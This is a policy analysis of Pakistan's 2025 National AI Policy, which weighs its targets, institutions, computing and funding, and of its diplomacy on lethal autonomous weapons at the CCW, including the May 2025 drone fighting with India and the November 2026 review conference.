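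MoITT wrote more about safeguards than about any regulator to enforce them. It wants human oversight of critical AI operations, especially in high-risk situations, and impact assessments of high-impact systems throughout their use. Outside auditors would examine automated decisions, and there would be a route to redress. Public bodies would have to list their AI systems in a public register. If the provinces took part, the register could show where police use face recognition, which is hard to establish now.

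These provisions call for rules that have yet to be written. The policy does not define "high-risk", and it calls for a legal framework with penalties but does not supply one. It again assigns guidelines on AI-made disinformation to an AI Directorate under the data protection commission, which has still not been formed. Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF Analyses Pakistans National AI Policy 2025* (2026) says the group's criticism of the 2023 draft remains relevant. That is right about the directorate, because MoITT repeated the mistake of placing it under a commission that does not exist.

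### What changed in the targets

MoITT gave itself more time to build the institutions but kept most of the deadlines for what they were supposed to achieve.

| Goal | 2023 draft | 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Fund | 2023 | 2026 |
| AI Directorate | 2024 | 2026 |
| Awareness among 90 per cent of people with internet access | 2026 | 2026 |
| 1,000 funded research projects | 2026 | 2026 |
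| AI patents | More than 2,000 filings by 2026 | 1,000 registrations by 2026 |
| 1 million people trained | 2027 | 2027 |
| Civic use of AI | 50 municipalities by 2030 | 50 civic and social projects by 2026 |

Some of these dates were unrealistic from the start. The ministry planned to fund 400 projects a year, so it would have funded fewer than 600 between August 2025 and the end of 2026. The awareness target also lacks a starting figure, since the policy describes current awareness only as "low". Without one, even a survey at the end of 2026 could not show how much the policy had changed awareness.

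Some press figures differ from the official text. Dawn's *Federal cabinet approves National AI Policy 2025* (2025) reported 50,000 civic projects, 1,000 local AI products and a million trained professionals by 2030. The 50,000 is probably an error, because the policy's own table of targets lists 50 civic projects and Abbasi's *Pakistan unveils National AI Policy to boost innovation and economic growth* reported "over 50". The table also has no target for 1,000 products, though it lists 1,000 research projects and 1,000 patents.

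The training deadline matters more. To train a million people by the end of 2027, the government would have needed to train more than 400,000 a year from August 2025. The policy also keeps the draft's slower pace of 200,000 a year, which fits a deadline at the end of 2030 much better, since that would require about 185,000 a year. Officials seem to have adopted the later date. In July 2026 the head of the Prime Minister's Youth Programme, Rana Mashhood Ahmad Khan, was promoting the policy in New York, and News Makers ran the headline *Pakistan Aims to Train One Million AI Professionals by 2030* (2026).

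### Does the AI Council exist?

In early February 2026, six months after the cabinet's approval, the council did not formally exist. Despite its headline, ProPakistani's *Govt Forms Pakistan’s First-Ever AI Council to Guide Policy, Funding* (2026) reported that MoITT had received most of the nominations but had not yet issued the formal notification. The Express Tribune (2026) also reported that the government had not issued the notification.

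The reason was partly the council's design. According to Dawn's *Implementation of AI policy falters months after approval*, an IT ministry official complained of a "limited presence" of AI experts on the council and wanted to amend its membership. Sources told the Express Tribune that the government wanted to add foreign specialists and keep the traditional bureaucracy from dominating the council. Yet the ministry had filled it with senior civil servants only months earlier. Dawn also blamed silence from the provinces, whose chief secretaries were to sit on the council.

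Later evidence is weaker. In September, IANS's *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* (2026) said the government had yet to establish the council. IANS, an Indian news agency, was repeating a European Times report that compared Pakistan unfavourably with India. The claim fits the February reports but does not confirm that nothing had changed since. No official Pakistani notice of the council's formation has come to light, so the council probably still did not exist in the autumn.

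By December the government had also strengthened MoITT's position by amending the Rules of Business, which govern how federal bodies work together. The amendment requires these bodies to consult the ministry on decisions about AI, cybersecurity and the protection of government data. Malik (2026) reported the change on 5 December in *Pakistan Requires Federal Agencies to Consult IT Ministry on AI*. The duty covers only federal bodies and may not give the ministry a veto.

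### Training, computing and money

In February 2026, according to Dawn, the government was carrying out only the awareness and readiness pillar, and officials presented a conference, Indus AI Week, as the first step. To stay on course to train a million people by the end of 2030, Pakistan needed to have trained about 250,000 by early December 2026. The government does not appear to have published a count, and it would also need to say what qualifies as training.

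The clearest sign of progress is a three-year contract for AI chips and ready-made language models, which the state-run National Telecommunication Corporation signed in July 2026 with a private company, Data Vault Pakistan. Bilal (2026), in *Govt to Upgrade AI Infrastructure Across Public Sector in 3-Year Plan*, reported that the corporation would install Nvidia chips in government data centres to keep sensitive data in Pakistan. The models include Meta's Llama 3.1 and two Chinese families, Qwen and Kimi. The report did not give the number of chips or the price, and the chips had not yet been installed.

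The government also plans much larger spending. Dunya News' *Pakistan plans Rs283b AI ecosystem programme* (2026) describes a National AI Ecosystem Development Programme costing Rs283 billion from 2026 to 2031. It would support start-ups, bring AI into public services and develop rules for responsible use. The government proposed Rs185 million for the first year, 2026–27, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the total and would leave an average of about Rs71 billion for each of the next four years.

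A small first payment can't cover much computing or research, though it can be sensible if officials spend the year on design and approvals. It is unclear whether the final budget kept the Rs185 million. In late October the parliamentary affairs minister, Tariq Fazal Chaudhry, still described the programme to the Senate as among the government's most significant "upcoming" measures, according to Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026).

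Chaudhry also repeated a February 2026 pledge to invest $1 billion in AI by 2030. The money is for computing under Pakistani control, research and national skills programmes, according to *Pakistan joins new global AI body as founding member* (Ijaz, 2026). The ecosystem programme's Rs283 billion is almost exactly $1 billion at around Rs280 to the dollar, so the two may be largely the same money, and adding them together could count most of it twice.

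### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Pakistan moved faster on its international plans. In May 2026, during a visit to China, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif backed Beijing's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July, Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar signed its founding agreement, making Pakistan one of 29 founding members, alongside countries including China, Russia and Indonesia. The organisation is based in Shanghai and aims to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. The foreign ministry said Pakistan would use its membership to narrow the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries.

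Ijaz also quotes NCAI's chairman, Yasar Ayaz, who expected membership to strengthen AI collaboration with China. The reports do not mention money, chips or binding duties for members, so it is less certain how membership would do this. According to Radio Pakistan, Dar told the Senate in October that about fifty members had joined and that the first council meeting should take place in mid-December.

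Even as a member, Pakistan still depends on American technology. The telecommunication corporation's contract relies on Nvidia chips, and exports of the most advanced AI chips can require a US licence, as Baig (2026) points out in *Pakistan's AI checklist*. Baig wants the foreign ministry to treat access to chips as a diplomatic priority.

### The 2,000-megawatt plan

In May 2025 the finance ministry set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. Both use a lot of power. Bitcoin miners, for example, run computers around the clock to earn new units of the digital currency. Arab News' *Pakistan unveils national AI policy to boost innovation, jobs and ethical governance* (2025) described the electricity as surplus and the plan as a way to turn it into digital infrastructure.

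A power plant's owner has to repay construction loans even when the plant stands idle. If a data centre buys the spare electricity for more than it costs to generate, the difference helps to cover those fixed costs, and other customers might pay less. If it pays less than the generating cost, taxpayers or other customers have to make up the loss. The government sought a special tariff for data centres, and the International Monetary Fund, which lends to Pakistan, objected.

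Spare power also suits Bitcoin mining better than AI, because a miner can switch off when households need electricity, while a hospital or ministry that relies on an AI system needs it to keep running. Baig criticises the government for treating "speculative crypto mining" and national AI computing as the same priority, and recommends running AI on solar power with storage and a grid connection as backup.

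Baig lists chips, fibre links, cooling, land, backup power and maintenance staff among the things a data centre needs besides electricity, and the 2,000-megawatt announcement included none of them. There is no clear evidence that any AI data centre had opened under the plan by December 2026. The Nvidia chips in the July contract are for data centres the government already operates.

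## Calls for a ban on autonomous weapons and the drone fighting of May 2025

Pakistan was asking other countries to ban autonomous weapons years before it had an AI policy. It has worked for a treaty mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In May 2025 it fought a four-day conflict with India in which both sides used drones, and its officials have since cited it as evidence of the danger of autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to work on rules until 2028, without deciding whether the rules would be binding.

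### How the convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Some ban a weapon outright, such as lasers designed to blind people, while others restrict how armies use mines or incendiary weapons. Pakistan has joined all five protocols and wants a sixth on autonomous weapons.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a new protocol or hold up ordinary business. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

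States can get around the consensus rule through Article 8 of the convention, which lets any state propose negotiations on a protocol and requires a conference if a majority of the parties, 65 or more, agree. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, promoted this route before the November conference. But the countries with the most advanced weapons might stay out of the resulting treaty. Singapore made a similar point about any premature treaty at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

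Pakistan values the same consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, because it protects every state's "vital security interests", as Pakistan put it in a 2025 submission to the UN. One proposal in that forum would ban new production of fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, but leave existing stocks alone. Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva called such proposals a "non-starter" (Ahmad (2025), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*). Consensus lets Pakistan block a treaty it considers unfair, but it also lets Russia or the United States block the autonomous weapons treaty Pakistan wants.

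### From a simple ban to the 2023 proposal

Pakistan brought its call for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons to the CCW in 2014, when the parties held their first expert meeting on the subject. It was still asking for a ban before the convention's fifth review conference in 2021. In a statement from that period, Pakistan called the weapons "illegal, unethical, inhumane and unaccountable" and asked the states developing them to stop production immediately.

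In March 2023 Pakistan offered a more detailed plan, the *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), which would ban some weapons and regulate others. Much of the proposal's reasoning is about security. A country that risks few of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, strike first in a crisis, or carry out secret killings on another country's territory. Armed groups might also get hold of the technology.

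The proposal would prohibit the development, deployment and use of an autonomous weapon on any of six grounds:

- It takes decisions on the use of force without human control over that decision.
- It cannot tell civilians and people who are out of the fight from combatants, or it strikes civilian objects indiscriminately.
- It causes unnecessary suffering.
- It cannot take all feasible precautions to protect civilians.
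- It causes incidental civilian harm greater than the expected military advantage.
- People cannot adequately predict, understand and explain its effects.

Four of these grounds, from telling civilians from combatants to incidental harm, largely restate the existing law of war, but the wording on incidental harm is awkward. Existing law prohibits a particular attack if the harm a commander could expect beforehand would be excessive. Pakistan's draft refers to the harm a weapon "causes", which nobody can know while engineers are still developing it. A weapon that meets this standard in an empty desert could also fail it in a town.

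The grounds of human control and predictability would add more to the law, but Pakistan did not define human control. An officer might, for example, order a drone to destroy any radar it finds in a certain area over the next hour. The officer has decided to use force, but the drone picks the target. Elsewhere in the paper, Pakistan objects to handing "target selection and engagement" to machines, which suggests that it would ban this drone. Yet its rules for permitted weapons require them to be reliable in the "identification and selection of potential targets", so it must have expected machines to do some of the selecting. Negotiators would need to settle this first because it determines which weapons the ban covers.

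### Limits on weapons that stay under human control

Pakistan's rules for the remaining weapons would bar them from changing their targets or the situation in which they operate without a person's explicit approval. A person would have to be able to interrupt them at every stage, and their designers would have to limit how long and over what area they could operate.

It could attack only objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks or air defence radars. A bridge would not qualify just because an army was using it. Read literally, the clause also protects soldiers, since they are not objects. That would go well beyond existing law, which allows attacks on soldiers unless they have surrendered or are out of the fight.

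Designers would also have to ensure that the weapon worked only where no civilians or civilian objects were present. This would rule out cities and much of the farmland along the border between Indian and Pakistani Punjab. This requirement seems to me the most demanding in the proposal, and the one armies would resist most. The scope of these limits is also unclear. A remotely piloted drone has "human control over the decision to use force", so the text could cover ordinary drones that many countries, including Pakistan, already fly.

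Under Pakistan's proposal, the people who control a weapon would remain answerable for what it does, in line with the general law on state responsibility. Governments would have to create ways to investigate suspected violations and provide redress. Pakistan dismissed purely national reviews of weapons because other countries cannot verify them, and it called verification a key part of any binding rules. But the proposal includes no inspectors or other means of checking, although it leaves room for a technical annex. Checking would be hard in any case, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other.

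Paragraph 31 warns that failure to agree on rules would "oblige states to defend themselves with the capabilities at their disposal". This warning puts pressure on the large military powers, but it also keeps Pakistan's options open. Pakistan was offering to accept limits that also bound its rivals, and it did not promise to hold back while talks continued.

### India's position

India wants the talks to continue but is in less of a hurry to turn them into a treaty. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, it asked for enough time to "continue deliberations" and warned against stigmatising new technology, according to the United Nations transcript. It also wanted countries to compare how they apply the principles they have already agreed. Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, listed India with the United States, Russia and Israel among the "key opponents of negotiations",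 according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

India did not reject an instrument outright in September, so that label overstates what it said. The practical difference is still large, because a group that deliberates can meet for years without producing a treaty text. Austria told the same meeting that another such mandate would not solve the outstanding issues.

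Pakistan and India do agree that the work should stay inside the CCW and that new rules must respect the security of every state. For Pakistan, that means limiting the advantage of a richer neighbour. India told the meeting that states "inhabit different security realities" and that an instrument should take everyone's concerns into account. Pakistan did not speak in the two sessions that the UN transcripts cover.

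### The drones of May 2025

India struck sites in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan for those killings, and Pakistan denied involvement. The fighting ended with a ceasefire on 10 May.

On 8 May Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops, Israeli-made loitering munitions that circle over an area and then crash into a target. It said another drone had hit a military target near Lahore and wounded four soldiers. India said it had disabled an air defence system in Lahore. The next day, Indian officers said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places overnight, and tentatively identified some as the Songar, a small armed drone from Turkey.

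These numbers cannot be compared directly, because Pakistan counted the drones it said it had destroyed, while India counted the drones it said Pakistan had sent. Each government also had reason to exaggerate, since a large number made its enemy look more aggressive and its own air defences look more capable.

The information war also involved AI. A deepfake appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian media outlets repeated it.

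In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the UN Security Council that one nuclear-armed state had used "autonomous munitions" and cruise missiles against another, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025). He said this showed the dangers of AI and called for a ban on applications without meaningful human control. A few weeks later Ahmad told a General Assembly committee that India had attacked with "autonomous loitering munitions", and called it the first use of such capabilities between nuclear-armed states. He described Pakistan's response as precise and did not mention its own drones.

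Neither man offered evidence that a weapon had chosen its own target. "Autonomous" can also describe a drone that holds its course or flies to stored coordinates without a pilot, after a person has chosen the target. To show that a drone chose its own target, investigators would need the control software from a wreck or a record of the signals between drone and operator. Neither government appears to have published such evidence, so the claim that the Harops were autonomous in the sense Pakistan wants to ban is unproven.

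### The Harop under Pakistan's own rules

The Harop is a useful test of the 2023 proposal because it can fall close to the limit of what the proposal would ban. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, says an operator watches the drone's video, picks the target and can call off the attack. The company's older Harpy was built to find and strike radars by itself.

If an Indian operator chose each target on a screen, the ban would probably not cover the Harop, because the operator controlled the decision and could look for civilians and stop the attack. The Harop also carries an ordinary explosive warhead, so it would not be banned for causing unnecessary suffering. If the drone instead locked onto a radar signal without anyone's approval, it would fail the requirement for human control, unless an order given before launch was enough. The drone also could not tell from the signal who was near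 the antenna.

The limits on permitted weapons would be harder to meet. The Harop could satisfy the conditions on targets and duration, because an air defence radar is a military object by nature and the drone can stay in the air only for a limited time. But meeting the requirement that a person can always interrupt the weapon depends on the radio link, which the other side may jam. The drone would then do whatever its designers programmed it to do without a signal.

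A Harop sent to Lahore would break the rule in Pakistan's proposal against operating where civilians are present, even with a careful operator and a perfect link. The proposal would therefore forbid the attack mainly because of its location, whether or not the weapon was autonomous. The same rule would cover armed Pakistani drones over Indian towns. Pakistan has not said whether it applied any of these limits to its own drones in May 2025.

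### After the fighting

In 2025 Pakistan told the UN that it "neither wants, nor is engaged in an arms race" in South Asia. It had proposed regional arms control and a balance of conventional forces. But that August, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had already announced a new Army Rocket Force to strengthen Pakistan's conventional firepower. The announcement is consistent with the warning in paragraph 31, though the force is built around missiles and is not evidence that Pakistan is developing autonomous weapons.

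### The text of September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had been working since 2024 on elements of a possible instrument. It adopted them by consensus in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which the group had never agreed on before. They also require "control and human judgment" so that armies comply with the law of war.

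Everyone agreed to the text only after it had lost much of its detail. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The table compares Pakistan's 2023 proposal with what delegates and the Red Cross said about the resulting text.

| Pakistan's proposal, 2023 | Experts' text, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use force | Control and human judgment, to ensure compliance with the law |
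| Ban on weapons with unpredictable effects | No such ban, but people must be able to understand the anticipated effects |
| Human approval before a weapon changes its targets | Left out |
| Only military objects as targets | No ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people |
| Accountability for those in control | Kept, but without a requirement to trace how a system was used |

Pakistan won agreement on the general principle of human control but did not get several of the rules that would have put it into practice. The United States wanted more time on some of these rules, including when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for any new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

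### The November 2026 review conference

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

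The compromise is to develop rules by 2028 and leave open whether they will be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws found it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Pakistan now has a deadline but no assurance of the protocol it has asked for, and any one of the 128 parties can still block the result in 2028.

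Pakistan was probably among the 100 or so countries, but the Reuters report in The News International does not name them, and no Pakistani statement from the conference has been found. The best evidence is Pakistan's earlier record. In its 2025 submission, Pakistan called for a binding protocol against weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with the law of war. It has also urged a "handful of states" to stop opposing negotiations, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan pushes for talks for regulating autonomous weapons systems*.

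Supporters far outnumber the 65 parties needed to call a conference under Article 8, but enough of them would have to be willing to use that route. Pakistan might be reluctant. When a group of countries first took the subject to the General Assembly in 2023, Pakistan said talks on these weapons should stay with the CCW's expert group. An Article 8 conference would still be under the CCW, but it could produce a treaty that India did not join. Pakistan would then have to choose between accepting limits that its main rival had refused and staying out of a treaty it had spent years requesting.

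### AI and nuclear weapons

Pakistan is also concerned that AI could escalate a crisis with India, since both countries have nuclear weapons. In its 2025 submission, Pakistan argued that AI shortens the time leaders have to think and may give them false confidence that they could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. A faulty or manipulated warning system could also start a war by mistake. Pakistan supports keeping human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and has urged all nuclear-armed states to do the same.

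Pakistan repeated this four days after the Geneva conference. On 25 November 2026, its ambassador to the UN, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council that decisions to use nuclear weapons "must remain under human control". He also said states must never use AI to target the systems that command nuclear forces, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

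Pakistan may nonetheless have abstained on General Assembly resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, but the only evidence is an unofficial tally. An abstention would not necessarily contradict what Shah said, because a government can insist that a person makes the final decision and still want AI to process warnings or intelligence. Pakistan also prefers to negotiate nuclear questions in the Conference on Disarmament, where it cannot be outvoted and where it proposed a new agenda item on military AI in 2023.
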